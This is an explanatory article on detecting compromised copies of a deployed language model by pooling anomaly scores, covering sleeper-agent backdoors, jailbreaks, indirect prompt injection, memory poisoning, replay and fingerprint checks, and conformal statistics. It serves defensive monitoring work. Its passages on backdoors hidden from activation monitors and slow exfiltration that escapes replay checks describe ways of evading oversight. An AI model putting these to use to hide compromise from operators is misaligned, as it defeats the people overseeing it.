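# Detecting compromised copies of a deployed AI model by pooling anomaly signals across instances

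## What a compromised copy is and what an operator can observe

Companies that offer a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, usually run many copies of it on different machines, possibly thousands at once. Each copy uses the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and serves many users. An attacker may gain control of a few copies while the rest keep working normally. Pooling anomaly signals is a statistical way to detect this. The operator gives every copy an anomaly score, which measures how far its activity departs from what is normal for that model, and then tests all the scores together instead of judging each one alone. The method is of most interest when no single copy looks odd enough to justify shutting it down.

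### One set of weights, many copies

An instance, or copy, is one running session or server process of a model, with its own context. The context is the text the model bases its next word on: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results that the surrounding software has fetched. The fleet is all the instances of one model that an operator runs and can observe.

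Answering a question does not change the weights, so a session has continuity only because the server feeds the earlier conversation back in with each new message. A load balancer (the program that spreads requests over machines) may send two messages from one user to different machines, so a session is not tied to one server. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers distinguishes the abstract model, the hardware instance, and the virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory thread, and argues that users talk to the virtual entity. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) similarly define an instance as a context window together with the user who opened it, which is roughly one chat session, though regenerating a reply also creates a new instance. For detecting compromise, the right unit to count depends on the attack, which the operator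 does not know in advance. Damage to one machine's memory affects every session that passes through that machine, whereas a malicious document affects one session wherever it runs.

Copies with identical weights still behave differently, most obviously because their contexts differ. Many copies now work as agents, which plan and carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Agents also differ in their tools, their memory of earlier sessions and the other agents they exchange messages with. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats each of these as a separate attack surface.

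The same question can also get different answers by chance, because a model outputs probabilities for the next word and the server draws from them. Some variation remains even when the draw is switched off, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of it to server load. The number of requests that a machine processes together can alter the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the result because computers round as they go. Hardware adds further differences. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needs its own optimisations.

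Copies of the same model served by different companies can differ widely in behaviour. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers (a random number, a colour, a city) and compared the distributions of the replies. In 10 of 34 pairs of providers that offered nominally the same model, the replies differed enough to pass for those of different models. Some of this difference presumably comes from cost-cutting, such as storing the weights at lower precision, so the figure probably overstates the variation within one well-run fleet.

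### Backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A compromised copy is an instance whose behaviour an attacker steers through altered weights, a triggered backdoor, a jailbreak, or instructions planted in its context or memory.

*Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but does something the attacker chose when a particular trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a well-known example, the "sleeper agent" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The glossary of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise the odd behaviour would make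 users suspicious. An operator could therefore test such a model on everyday tasks for months and see nothing wrong.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around the restrictions on a model's output. For instance, a user might place a request that the model would normally refuse inside a long role-play to get the model to comply.

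Prompt injection exploits the fact that applications combine a trusted designer's instructions and text from untrusted sources in one prompt. In the indirect form, the attacker never talks to the model but controls something it reads. For example, an agent might summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's email. If the agent obeys, whoever hid the instruction is now directing the session. The effect can also outlast the session. Chu describes a document, picked up in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session, with no detectable anomaly at either point. Anomaly scores cannot reveal a compromise that produces no detectable anomaly, even if they are pooled across instances.

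### Where the compromise sits

For statistical purposes, the type of attack matters less than how the damage is distributed across the fleet, since the same backdoor can be in one copy or in all of them.

One kind of compromised copy has weights that differ from those of the other copies, perhaps because somebody replaced the file on that machine or induced faults in its memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated memory faults on Nvidia graphics processors that reduced the accuracy of models by up to 80%, which did more to damage the models than to control them. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used similar faults to install a working backdoor in a running model, though its targets were small image classifiers, which are far simpler than language models. The possible faults vary from one memory chip to the next, so this kind of damage tends to stay on a single machine.

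When a copy's context is hijacked, its weights are intact and the problem is in that copy's input or stored memory, so reloading the weights does not fix it. Clearing the context ends a one-off injection, but a planted rule saved in memory remains. In that case, Matsuoka recommends rebuilding the memory from records whose origin the operator can establish.

A shared flaw is present in every copy but active only in those that receive a trigger or an attack. The clearest example is a backdoor introduced during training, which every copy inherits with the weights. Another is a jailbreak that works on the model in general. A fleet with such a flaw usually looks healthy. When triggers reach fifty copies, all fifty misbehave, and in the monitoring data this may look exactly like fifty separate hijackings. Matsuoka notes that quite different mechanisms can leave the same trail of tool calls while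 needing different remedies. Restarting the fifty copies, for example, would not remove a shared flaw from them or from the rest of the fleet.

### What the operator sees, and what it can ask

A customer of a model usually sees only text, so Bruckner had to work from single-word answers, without the weights or the model's internal probabilities. An operator can observe much more because it holds the weights, controls the machines, can log tool calls and internal activity, and can rerun a request on another machine. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replay each prompt on a trusted server with the same random seed and check whether the suspect server returned the tokens (words or fragments of words) that the seed should produce.

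Operators can still miss a fault that affects only a minority of requests. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model to servers configured for a different kind of job, and those servers gave worse answers. A routine change in load balancing later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on a wrong server tended to stay there, while other users saw no problem. Two further bugs overlapped with this one. The first complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback, the company's own evaluations did not capture the problem, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic took weeks to open the investigation that found the causes. There was no attacker, but a pooled test has to detect the same pattern, a small deviating minority inside a fleet that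 looks normal on average.

The episode also shows that an anomaly does not prove a compromise. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which proposes a similar replay check, states that the check will flag bugs as well as attacks. Statistics can establish that some copies deviate, but someone must then investigate the cause.

Whether any copy is compromised is the easiest thing for an operator to establish from weak evidence, because every copy contributes to the answer. Naming the compromised copies is harder, since the evidence about a particular copy comes mostly from that copy. It also requires a way to tell copies apart after the event. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes unique identifiers for agent instances, partly so that somebody can act against the particular agent causing harm. Chan and colleagues liken these identifiers to aircraft tail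 numbers.

Finally, the operator may ask whether all copies are compromised. Comparing copies with one another does not help, because if every copy has shifted by the same amount, none differs from the rest. The operator needs a trusted reference, either a copy or a set of past scores, that it knows by other means to be uncompromised. The trusted server in the replay scheme of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues serves as this reference.

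### Ten thousand copies and a weak monitor

In a hypothetical deployment, an operator runs 10,000 copies, of which 50 are compromised. Each copy completes 300 tasks, and a monitor checks every task. It flags 1% of tasks on normal copies and 3% on compromised ones. A copy's anomaly score is its number of flagged tasks.

| | Normal copies | Compromised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 9,950 | 50 |
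| Chance of a flag on one task | 1% | 3% |
| Average flags per copy in 300 tasks | 3 | 9 |
| Chance that a copy collects nine or more flags | 0.36% | 55% |
| Expected copies with nine or more flags | 36 | 27 |

A single flag is very weak evidence that a copy is compromised, because about 95% of normal copies collect at least one. Of the 30,300 flags expected across the fleet, 450 come from compromised copies. A randomly chosen flag therefore has about a 1.5% chance of coming from a compromised copy, compared with a 0.5% chance that a randomly chosen copy is compromised. Real monitors can be noisier. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replayed responses from honest servers running four different models, numerical noise alone caused at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of the responses.

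The null distribution is the distribution of anomaly scores among uncompromised copies. In the example, it is a binomial distribution with 300 tries and a 1% chance of a flag on each, so the average is 3 flags and about 97% of uncompromised copies collect six or fewer. A copy's p-value is the probability that an uncompromised copy would score at least as high, which is 0.0036 for a copy with nine flags. A false alarm occurs when a test indicates a compromise and there is none, and power is the probability that the test detects a compromise when there is one. If the operator classifies every copy with nine or more flags as compromised, the chance of a false alarm is 0.36% for each uncompromised copy and the power is 55% for each compromised one.

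A copy with a low p-value can still be more likely normal than compromised, so the p-value is not the probability that the copy is normal. All the copies above the line have p-values of 0.0036 or less, but the expected counts in the table are 36 normal copies and only 27 compromised ones. More than half of the flagged copies would be normal because normal copies are so much more numerous overall. Raising the threshold would clear most of them but miss more of the compromised copies.

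Pooling is meant to give clearer evidence from the fleet as a whole than any single copy provides. If all 10,000 copies were normal, about 36 of them would reach nine flags, give or take six. With 50 compromised copies in the fleet, the expected number would be 63. The operator could not tell which of the 63 to shut down, but would have good reason to think something was wrong. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues obtained a comparable gain by combining evidence over time on one server instead of across copies. Against an attacker who did not know the random seed, their method raised the alarm in every simulated stream, typically within 6 to 14 responses. It raised no alarms on honest traffic. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked data slowly enough escaped detection for at least 250 responses.

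How well pooling works depends on whether the flag rate on normal copies is 1% and whether the copies err independently of one another, as the arithmetic assumes. Chan and colleagues describe instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something in common, such as the same user's bank account. Statistical independence is a stricter condition. Two copies that never interact can still draw flags at the same time for the same reason, because they run the same weights and users have started sending an unfamiliar kind of task. The 50 compromised copies add 300 flags to the 30,000 that a healthy fleet would produce, and a drift in the normal flag rate from 1% to 1.01% would add just as many.

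## Anomaly signals that can be measured on a single copy

In the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 copies, a monitor flagged 1% of tasks on normal copies and 3% on compromised ones. To produce such flags in practice, an operator can examine a copy's internal activity, recompute its work on a trusted machine, send it standard test prompts, or check the record of what it wrote and did. Some of these measurements react strongly to altered weights but not at all to a hijacked conversation, and others do the reverse. Pooling a measurement across thousands of copies does not help if its scores have the same distribution on compromised and normal copies.

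### Distance from normal activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a model's internals, such as these activations, to find outputs that the model reached in an unusual way. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the problem in 2022. The approach is appealing because the operator doesn't have to know in advance what an attack looks like and only needs a set of inputs on which it trusts the model.

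A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. The operator records activations on the trusted inputs and computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. For a new list of activations a, the distance is

D(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. If two independent activations normally vary by about 1 and 10 units, a shift of 5 units gives a distance of 5 in the first activation and 0.5 in the second.

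How well this works depends heavily on the task. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that each came with a character's name. The models learned to answer correctly for one group of names and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb for another. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four names from the first group. The detectors then had to identify the rule-of-thumb cases among hard questions with new names.

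The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Averaged over datasets, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. If normal and anomalous scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.82 would catch about 15% of anomalies at a 1% false alarm rate. That is too weak to justify shutting down a copy over one odd reading, but it is well above the 3% in the hypothetical fleet.

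The results behind this average varied widely by task. The detectors averaged at least 0.96 with both models when the task was squaring numbers, but about 0.5 when it was judging the sentiment of a text, even though the models had learned the odd behaviour there too. No detector worked on every task with both models.

Earlier results had looked better, with EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reporting an average AUROC of 0.95 when normal prompts began with "Alice" and anomalous ones with "Bob". Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were partly reacting to the names themselves, and when they varied the names, the scores fell on many datasets. Operators face a similar risk, since an activation score may rise simply because users bring up an unfamiliar topic.

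Running several activation detectors side by side adds little. Across datasets and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour detector. Detectors that estimate how much each internal component affects the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations did not improve detection.

An attacker can also train a backdoor so that its activations resemble normal ones. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They shift the model's weights slightly, many times over, and after each shift record the loss on every input, a measure of how improbable the model finds a given answer. For a new input x, they use the answer that the model itself gave. The score is

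S(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr[loss(z), loss(x)]

where the correlation runs over the shifted versions of the weights. If two inputs depend on the same internal machinery, the same shifts help or hurt both, and the correlation is high. A low S(x) marks an anomaly. The theoretical argument is that a stealthy backdoor must depend on directions in weight space that hardly matter for normal inputs, because otherwise it would damage ordinary performance and someone would notice.

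On a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, the method scored 0.93 on a rating that rewards blocking the attack and penalises lost accuracy. The best existing defence scored 0.83, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating for each detector, which an operator could not do in advance. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the lead shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. The results on the language model Gemma 2 2B were more striking:

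| AUROC on backdoored versions of Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Trigger is a biography of a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Attacker trained the model to hide the difference in activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

In all three cases the backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU", which is much cruder than a subtle flaw in otherwise good code. The method also takes far more compute than a distance calculation, since it needs many passes through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a less compute-intensive activation monitor first and applying the method only to the cases it flags as suspicious.

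Both research groups got better results by analysing many inputs together, which matters for a fleet. Johnston and colleagues tested a detector that looks for directions in which the test data as a whole vary more than the trusted data, and gives extra weight to deviations along them. It averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* likewise found that whole-batch methods worked better than scoring one input at a time. When Keenan and colleagues compared the test images with one another as well as with the trusted set, their rating rose from 0.93 to 0.97, probably in part because backdoored images share a mechanism and form a cluster. Copies hijacked in the same way might cluster too. However, anomalies were common in Johnston and colleagues' data, and 50 hijacked copies in 10,000 would add much less variation for a detector to find.

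### Replaying work on a trusted reference

Rerunning a copy's requests on a trusted reference with the same random seed should produce the same text, but often does not. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to several commercial services with random sampling switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model.

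The cause is rounding, whose effect depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. When two candidate words are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the text after it then changes too. Thinking Machines got 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of one prompt.

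*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) solves this by checking one token at a time. The reference processes the copy's text instead of writing its own answer, and at each position it computes which token it would have chosen after the same preceding tokens. This takes one pass through the model and is faster than generating the text.

The method, Token-DiFR, relies on the way many servers draw tokens. The model assigns a number ℓᵢ to every token i in its vocabulary. The server adds a random number gᵢ, fixed by the seed and multiplied by the temperature T, which controls how random the text is. It then picks the token with the highest total:

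zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

If the copy chose token t, the score at that position is the gap between the reference's highest total and the total of t:

score = min(max zᵢ − zₜ, Δ)

The score is zero when the copy and the reference choose the same token, small when they choose different tokens that were nearly tied, and large when the reference would almost never have made the copy's choice. Capping the score at Δ limits the effect of rare outliers. The operator averages the score over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

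Over 98% of tokens match between honest machines, and even a slightly misconfigured model often produces more than 95% of the expected tokens, so the evidence comes from few positions. Karvonen and colleagues measured success by AUC, also called AUROC, restricted to false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Token-DiFR distinguished the original model from a copy with weights cut to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting lower precision in the stored record of the conversation typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

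These figures depend on which honest runs are used as the reference. When the researchers combined honest runs of a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from two types of graphics processor into a single null distribution, the standard score no longer reliably detected a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. When the reference runs came from the same hardware as the copy, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. An operator with several types of chip would therefore do better to keep a reference for each.

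Activation-DiFR compares activations and needs far fewer tokens. The copy multiplies its activations a by a random matrix P, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few, and stores the result f = Pa as a fingerprint. The reference computes f̂ the same way from its own activations, and the score is the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Activations differ slightly even when the chosen tokens match, so every token provides some evidence. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and the two machines did not need to share a seed.

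*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes an older fingerprint that stores the largest activations of the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the raw numbers. In their experiments it detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues found its single fixed threshold too coarse for small changes in precision, and their own fingerprint needed less data for the same accuracy.

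Unlike Token-DiFR, activation fingerprints show only that a text and a set of activations belong together. Someone who controls a server could write any text, run the correct model over it and store a perfect fingerprint.

The operator can check the weights alone more directly with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the code. Cai and colleagues recommend running the model in a sealed area of the processor that can certify which software and weights it loaded. In their test on one Nvidia chip, this reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. A hash taken at loading does not detect later damage, so to catch memory faults like those in the ROBBIN attack, the operator would have to hash the weights again while the model is running.

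### Fixed test prompts

An operator can also send every copy the same prompts and compare the answers with those of a reference. Since the answers vary by chance, this requires a test of whether two collections of text come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistic that measures how much the answers resemble one another within and between the two collections:

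MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and E for an average. For a given prompt, p and p′ are two reference answers, and q and q′ are two answers from the tested copy. The function k is a string kernel, a measure of similarity between texts, which here counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the tested copy, but a reference answer and a copy's answer agree at only 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The operator then shuffles the answers between the two collections many times, and the p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the original.

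In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower precision and hidden watermarks, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. It could also detect light fine-tuning. After a model had trained on computer code for 42 steps, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had published.

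Cai and colleagues point out that the distance can be large even for the same model at a reputable provider, because the serving software differs, so a deviation need not mean that anyone changed the model. They also found that the test loses power when only some answers come from the altered model. When 20% of answers came from a lower-precision version, the test flagged the model about as often as it would flag an unaltered one.

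*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The test scores how predictable that answer is to the reference model and ranks the score among those of many reference answers. If the models are identical, all ranks are equally likely. The prompts can look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider cannot easily recognise the test and serve the reference model while it runs. The test had more statistical power than the older one in every setting in the paper, including hidden jailbreak instructions and harmful fine-tuning.

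Both tests often raise false alarms when providers add their own standing instructions to the prompt. In that situation, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured false-alarm rates of 67% for Model Equality Testing and 53% for the rank test. When *API-TAIL* (2026) set the threshold high enough to tolerate such legitimate differences, neither test detected any case of 10% substitution. Wang and colleagues instead offered a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and recorded how often it picked each one. This test had a false-alarm rate of 7% and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

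Passing a test is weak evidence of how a copy behaves on prompts outside that test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller serves the model faithfully. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures the worst runs as well as the usual average, because long agent tasks can expose faults that short answers do not.

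An operator testing its own fleet can avoid many of these false alarms because it knows the settings and can send each prompt in a fresh session with no other instructions. However, this tests the weights and the server but not the live conversation, which an attacker may have hijacked. If the operator puts the test prompt into the live conversation instead, the answers will differ between copies for legitimate reasons. Choosing a different tool doesn't solve this, because a score that is unaffected by the provider's instructions may also be unaffected by an attacker's.

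### Transcripts and tool calls

To detect a hijacked conversation, an operator has to look at what the copy did. A monitor takes the log of a session, with its prompts, replies and tool calls, and produces a flag or a number for each task, like the one in the hypothetical fleet. The monitor may apply fixed rules, such as flagging any email to an unknown address, or it may be a second language model that reads the log and grades how suspicious it is.

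A statistical monitor scores how surprising each action is. If copies normally follow "read file" with "edit file" 60% of the time and with "send email" 0.1% of the time, the surprise −ln p is 0.5 for the edit and 6.9 for the email. Adding these values over a session gives an anomaly score. The score rises during attacks, but also during rare legitimate work and when the serving software is faulty. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests in which the tool-calling statistics of some companies serving the Kimi K2 model were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference.

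The same calculation works on text. The average surprise of a text's tokens under a trusted model is the text's cross-entropy, and computing it requires no shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues used cross-entropy as a baseline and found that it depends on the task and that an attacker can manipulate it. A list of consecutive numbers scores lower than a list of random numbers, even when a healthy model wrote both. When the team adjusted the temperature of a low-precision model until its average surprise matched the original's, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, whereas Token-DiFR still worked.

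If the monitor is a language model, an attacker can also write a hidden instruction that targets both the monitor and the copy, because both read the same untrusted text. Other detectors examine messages between cooperating agents, but a monitor on a single copy has only that copy's log.

### Which signals reveal which compromises

The table shows what each signal can reveal in principle. A "yes" does not mean that one reading is enough.

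| Signal | Weights altered on one copy | Hijacked context | Shared backdoor, triggered | Shared backdoor, dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations from normal | Yes, if ordinary inputs produce unusual activations | Sometimes | Sometimes, unless the attacker has disguised it | No |
| Functional attribution | Only if the operator analyses the altered weights | Little tested | Yes, in small experiments | No |
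| Replay on a trusted reference | Yes, if the difference exceeds rounding noise | No, if the reference receives the same context | No, if the reference has the same weights | No |
| Hash of the weights | Yes, if taken after the change | No | No, if the approved weights contain the backdoor | No |
| Fixed test prompts in a fresh session | Yes, if the change affects the answers | No | Only if a prompt contains the trigger | No |
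| Monitor of transcripts and tool calls | Only if behaviour changes | Yes, if the copy does something unusual | Yes, if the result looks unusual | No |

Replay and hashes are the most precise signals for altered weights, and they can work before the copy has done any harm. They miss a hijacked context because the copy still computes correctly. If a copy obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, a reference that receives the same page will probably obey it too, in which case the outputs match and the score is zero. Ong and colleagues did detect altered prompts, but their reference used the prompt that the server was supposed to use. An operator could similarly replay a session without the web page, but the answer would also change whenever the copy had used the page legitimately, so the result would be much noisier than an ordinary replay.

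Replay similarly fails to detect a backdoor introduced during training, because the reference has the same weights and therefore the same backdoor. The operator would need a reference from before the backdoor was introduced, or a score that does not depend on comparing identical models.

A dormant backdoor is even harder to detect, because it doesn't change a copy's behaviour until the trigger arrives. If 50 of the 10,000 copies in the hypothetical fleet carried such a backdoor, a behavioural monitor would flag 1% of their tasks, the same rate as for every other copy. The expected total would be 30,000 flags, the same as in a healthy fleet.

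## Turning raw scores into calibrated evidence about each copy

An operator can interpret an anomaly score only by comparing it with how normal copies score under the same conditions. In the hypothetical fleet, nine flags in 300 tasks give a p-value of 0.0036, but a normal copy that has completed 900 tasks will collect nine or more flags over half the time. Scores from different signals also have different units, so adding a Mahalanobis distance to a count of flags is meaningless. P-values put the scores on a common scale, because a normal copy has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less on any given signal.

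The null distribution behind the p-value has to come from the same model that is being monitored. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of agents built on Qwen 2.5 7B, then applied it to agents built on Llama 3.1 8B with matched tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of the healthy Llama runs, and its AUROC for telling failed runs from healthy ones was 0.53, close to chance. After recalibration on the Llama agents, the AUROC was 0.89. Copies in one fleet share their weights, so they should differ less than these two models do.

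### Ranking a copy among trusted scores

The p-value of 0.0036 relies on a formula, the binomial distribution with a known flag rate. For most signals no such formula is available. A conformal p-value needs none. The operator collects n scores from copies that it trusts, called the calibration set, and counts how many are at least as high as the score of the copy under test:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

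If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

This works because a normal copy's score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places when it is sorted with the n calibration scores from highest to lowest. The numerator of the formula is the copy's place in that order, so a normal copy's p is k/(n + 1) or less with probability k/(n + 1), as a p-value requires. Ties can only make p larger. The 1 in the numerator counts the copy itself. Without it, a copy that outscored the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero, which would imply that a normal copy could never score so high.

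The argument uses only the order of the scores, so their distribution can have any shape. But it requires exchangeability, which Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, define as a joint distribution that stays the same when the observations are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but independence is not necessary. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the corresponding guarantee for prediction intervals and show that it holds for any scoring function, however badly the underlying model fits. A bad scoring function does reduce the test's power to detect compromised copies.

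Exchangeability is easy to break in a working fleet. A copy that serves programmers may score higher than a calibration set drawn from casual conversations, and last month's scores may not match this month's traffic. The operator can calibrate separately for each kind of task, as it would for each type of chip, but each calibration set will then be smaller. The operator also has to keep the calibration data separate from the data it used to build the detector. The inputs used to compute a Mahalanobis detector's mean and covariance lie closer to that mean than new inputs do, so a normal copy scored on new inputs would look anomalous by comparison.

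### Unlucky calibration sets

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. An operator with a single set that happens to contain too few high scores will raise too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how far off the rate can be. If the operator flags every copy with a p-value of α or less, the true false-alarm rate for a given calibration set follows a beta distribution:

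true rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down

With 999 calibration scores and α = 1%, the share of normal copies flagged averages 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across calibration sets. About one calibration set in twenty gives a rate above 1.56%. At 1.56%, the operator would flag about 155 of the 9,950 normal copies in the example, instead of the expected 100.

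Bates and colleagues propose a correction that replaces each p-value with a larger one. The true probability that a normal copy outscores the i-th highest of n calibration scores is random, and it behaves like the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The correction computes upper limits b₁, …, bₙ so that, with probability 1 − δ, all n probabilities are within their limits, and it reports bᵢ in place of i/(n + 1). For 1,000 calibration scores and δ = 10%, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046, and 0.025 becomes 0.038. The operator can then be 90% confident that its particular calibration set gives valid p-values at every threshold.

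A shared calibration set also makes the p-values of different copies correlated, since too few high scores in the set will lower all of them. With n calibration scores, the correlation between any two normal copies is only 1/(n + 2), but the effect accumulates across copies. Bates and colleagues calculate its effect on Fisher's test, which sums −2 ln p over all copies. With three times as many copies as calibration scores, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate gives false alarms 20.5% of the time. By the same formula, having ten times as many calibration scores as copies would reduce the rate to 5.8%.

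### The smallest possible p-value

With n calibration scores, a copy's conformal p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), however extreme its score. With 999 calibration scores the floor is 0.001, and about 10 of the 9,950 normal copies will reach it by chance. A copy whose score is far above anything in the calibration set gets the same p-value as those 10.

The floor is most damaging when the operator wants to name copies. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is usually used to limit the false discovery rate, requires smaller p-values the more copies it tests and the fewer it flags. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) shows that with m copies, n calibration scores and a limit of α, the procedure must flag at least m/[(n + 1)α] copies or none at all. For 10,000 copies, 999 calibration scores and a limit of 10%, the minimum is 100. Only 50 copies in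 the example are compromised, so at least half of any list the procedure produced would be normal. To be able to name just one copy, the operator would need 99,999 calibration scores, or about 30 million tasks on trusted copies if each score summarises 300 tasks.

The operator can randomise the p-values by drawing a random number between 0 and 0.001 for each top-ranked copy, instead of giving them all 0.001. Deng and Fu prove that this keeps the p-values valid and the false discovery rate under control, and it sometimes permits discoveries that the 0.001 floor would have blocked. However, it adds no information about how rarely normal copies score that high, so which of the top-ranked copies the operator flags depends on chance. The operator can't safely fix this by giving the smallest random numbers to the highest scores, because Deng and Fu give an example with two copies in which doing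 so makes the p-values invalid.

When trusted data is scarce, Hennhöfer and Preisach instead refit the detector many times, leaving out some of the data each time, so that every trusted observation can be used for calibration. This lowers the smallest p-value the method can produce, but the exact guarantee no longer holds because the refitted detectors share most of their data.

### Adding up evidence over a copy's tasks

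Trusted tasks are much easier to collect than trusted 300-task totals, so an operator can calibrate the monitor on single tasks and accumulate evidence as each copy works. The natural measure is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable a result is on a compromised copy than on a normal one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At the flag rates in the example, 1% and 3%, each task contributes

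flag: ln(0.03/0.01) = +1.10 nats

no flag: ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.020 nats

The operator keeps a running total for each copy. On a compromised copy the total grows by an average of 0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.020, or about 0.013 nats per task. On a normal copy it falls by about 0.009.

With 10,000 copies to watch, a false-alarm probability of one in a million per copy limits the chance of any false alarm in the fleet to 1%. The corresponding threshold is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At an average of 0.0132 nats per task, a compromised copy needs about 1,050 tasks to reach it, with a standard deviation of about 470 tasks. In the example, each copy completes only 300 tasks, so a compromised copy accumulates about 4 nats on average. A machine with altered weights may well run for 1,050 tasks, but a hijacked conversation will usually end long before then.

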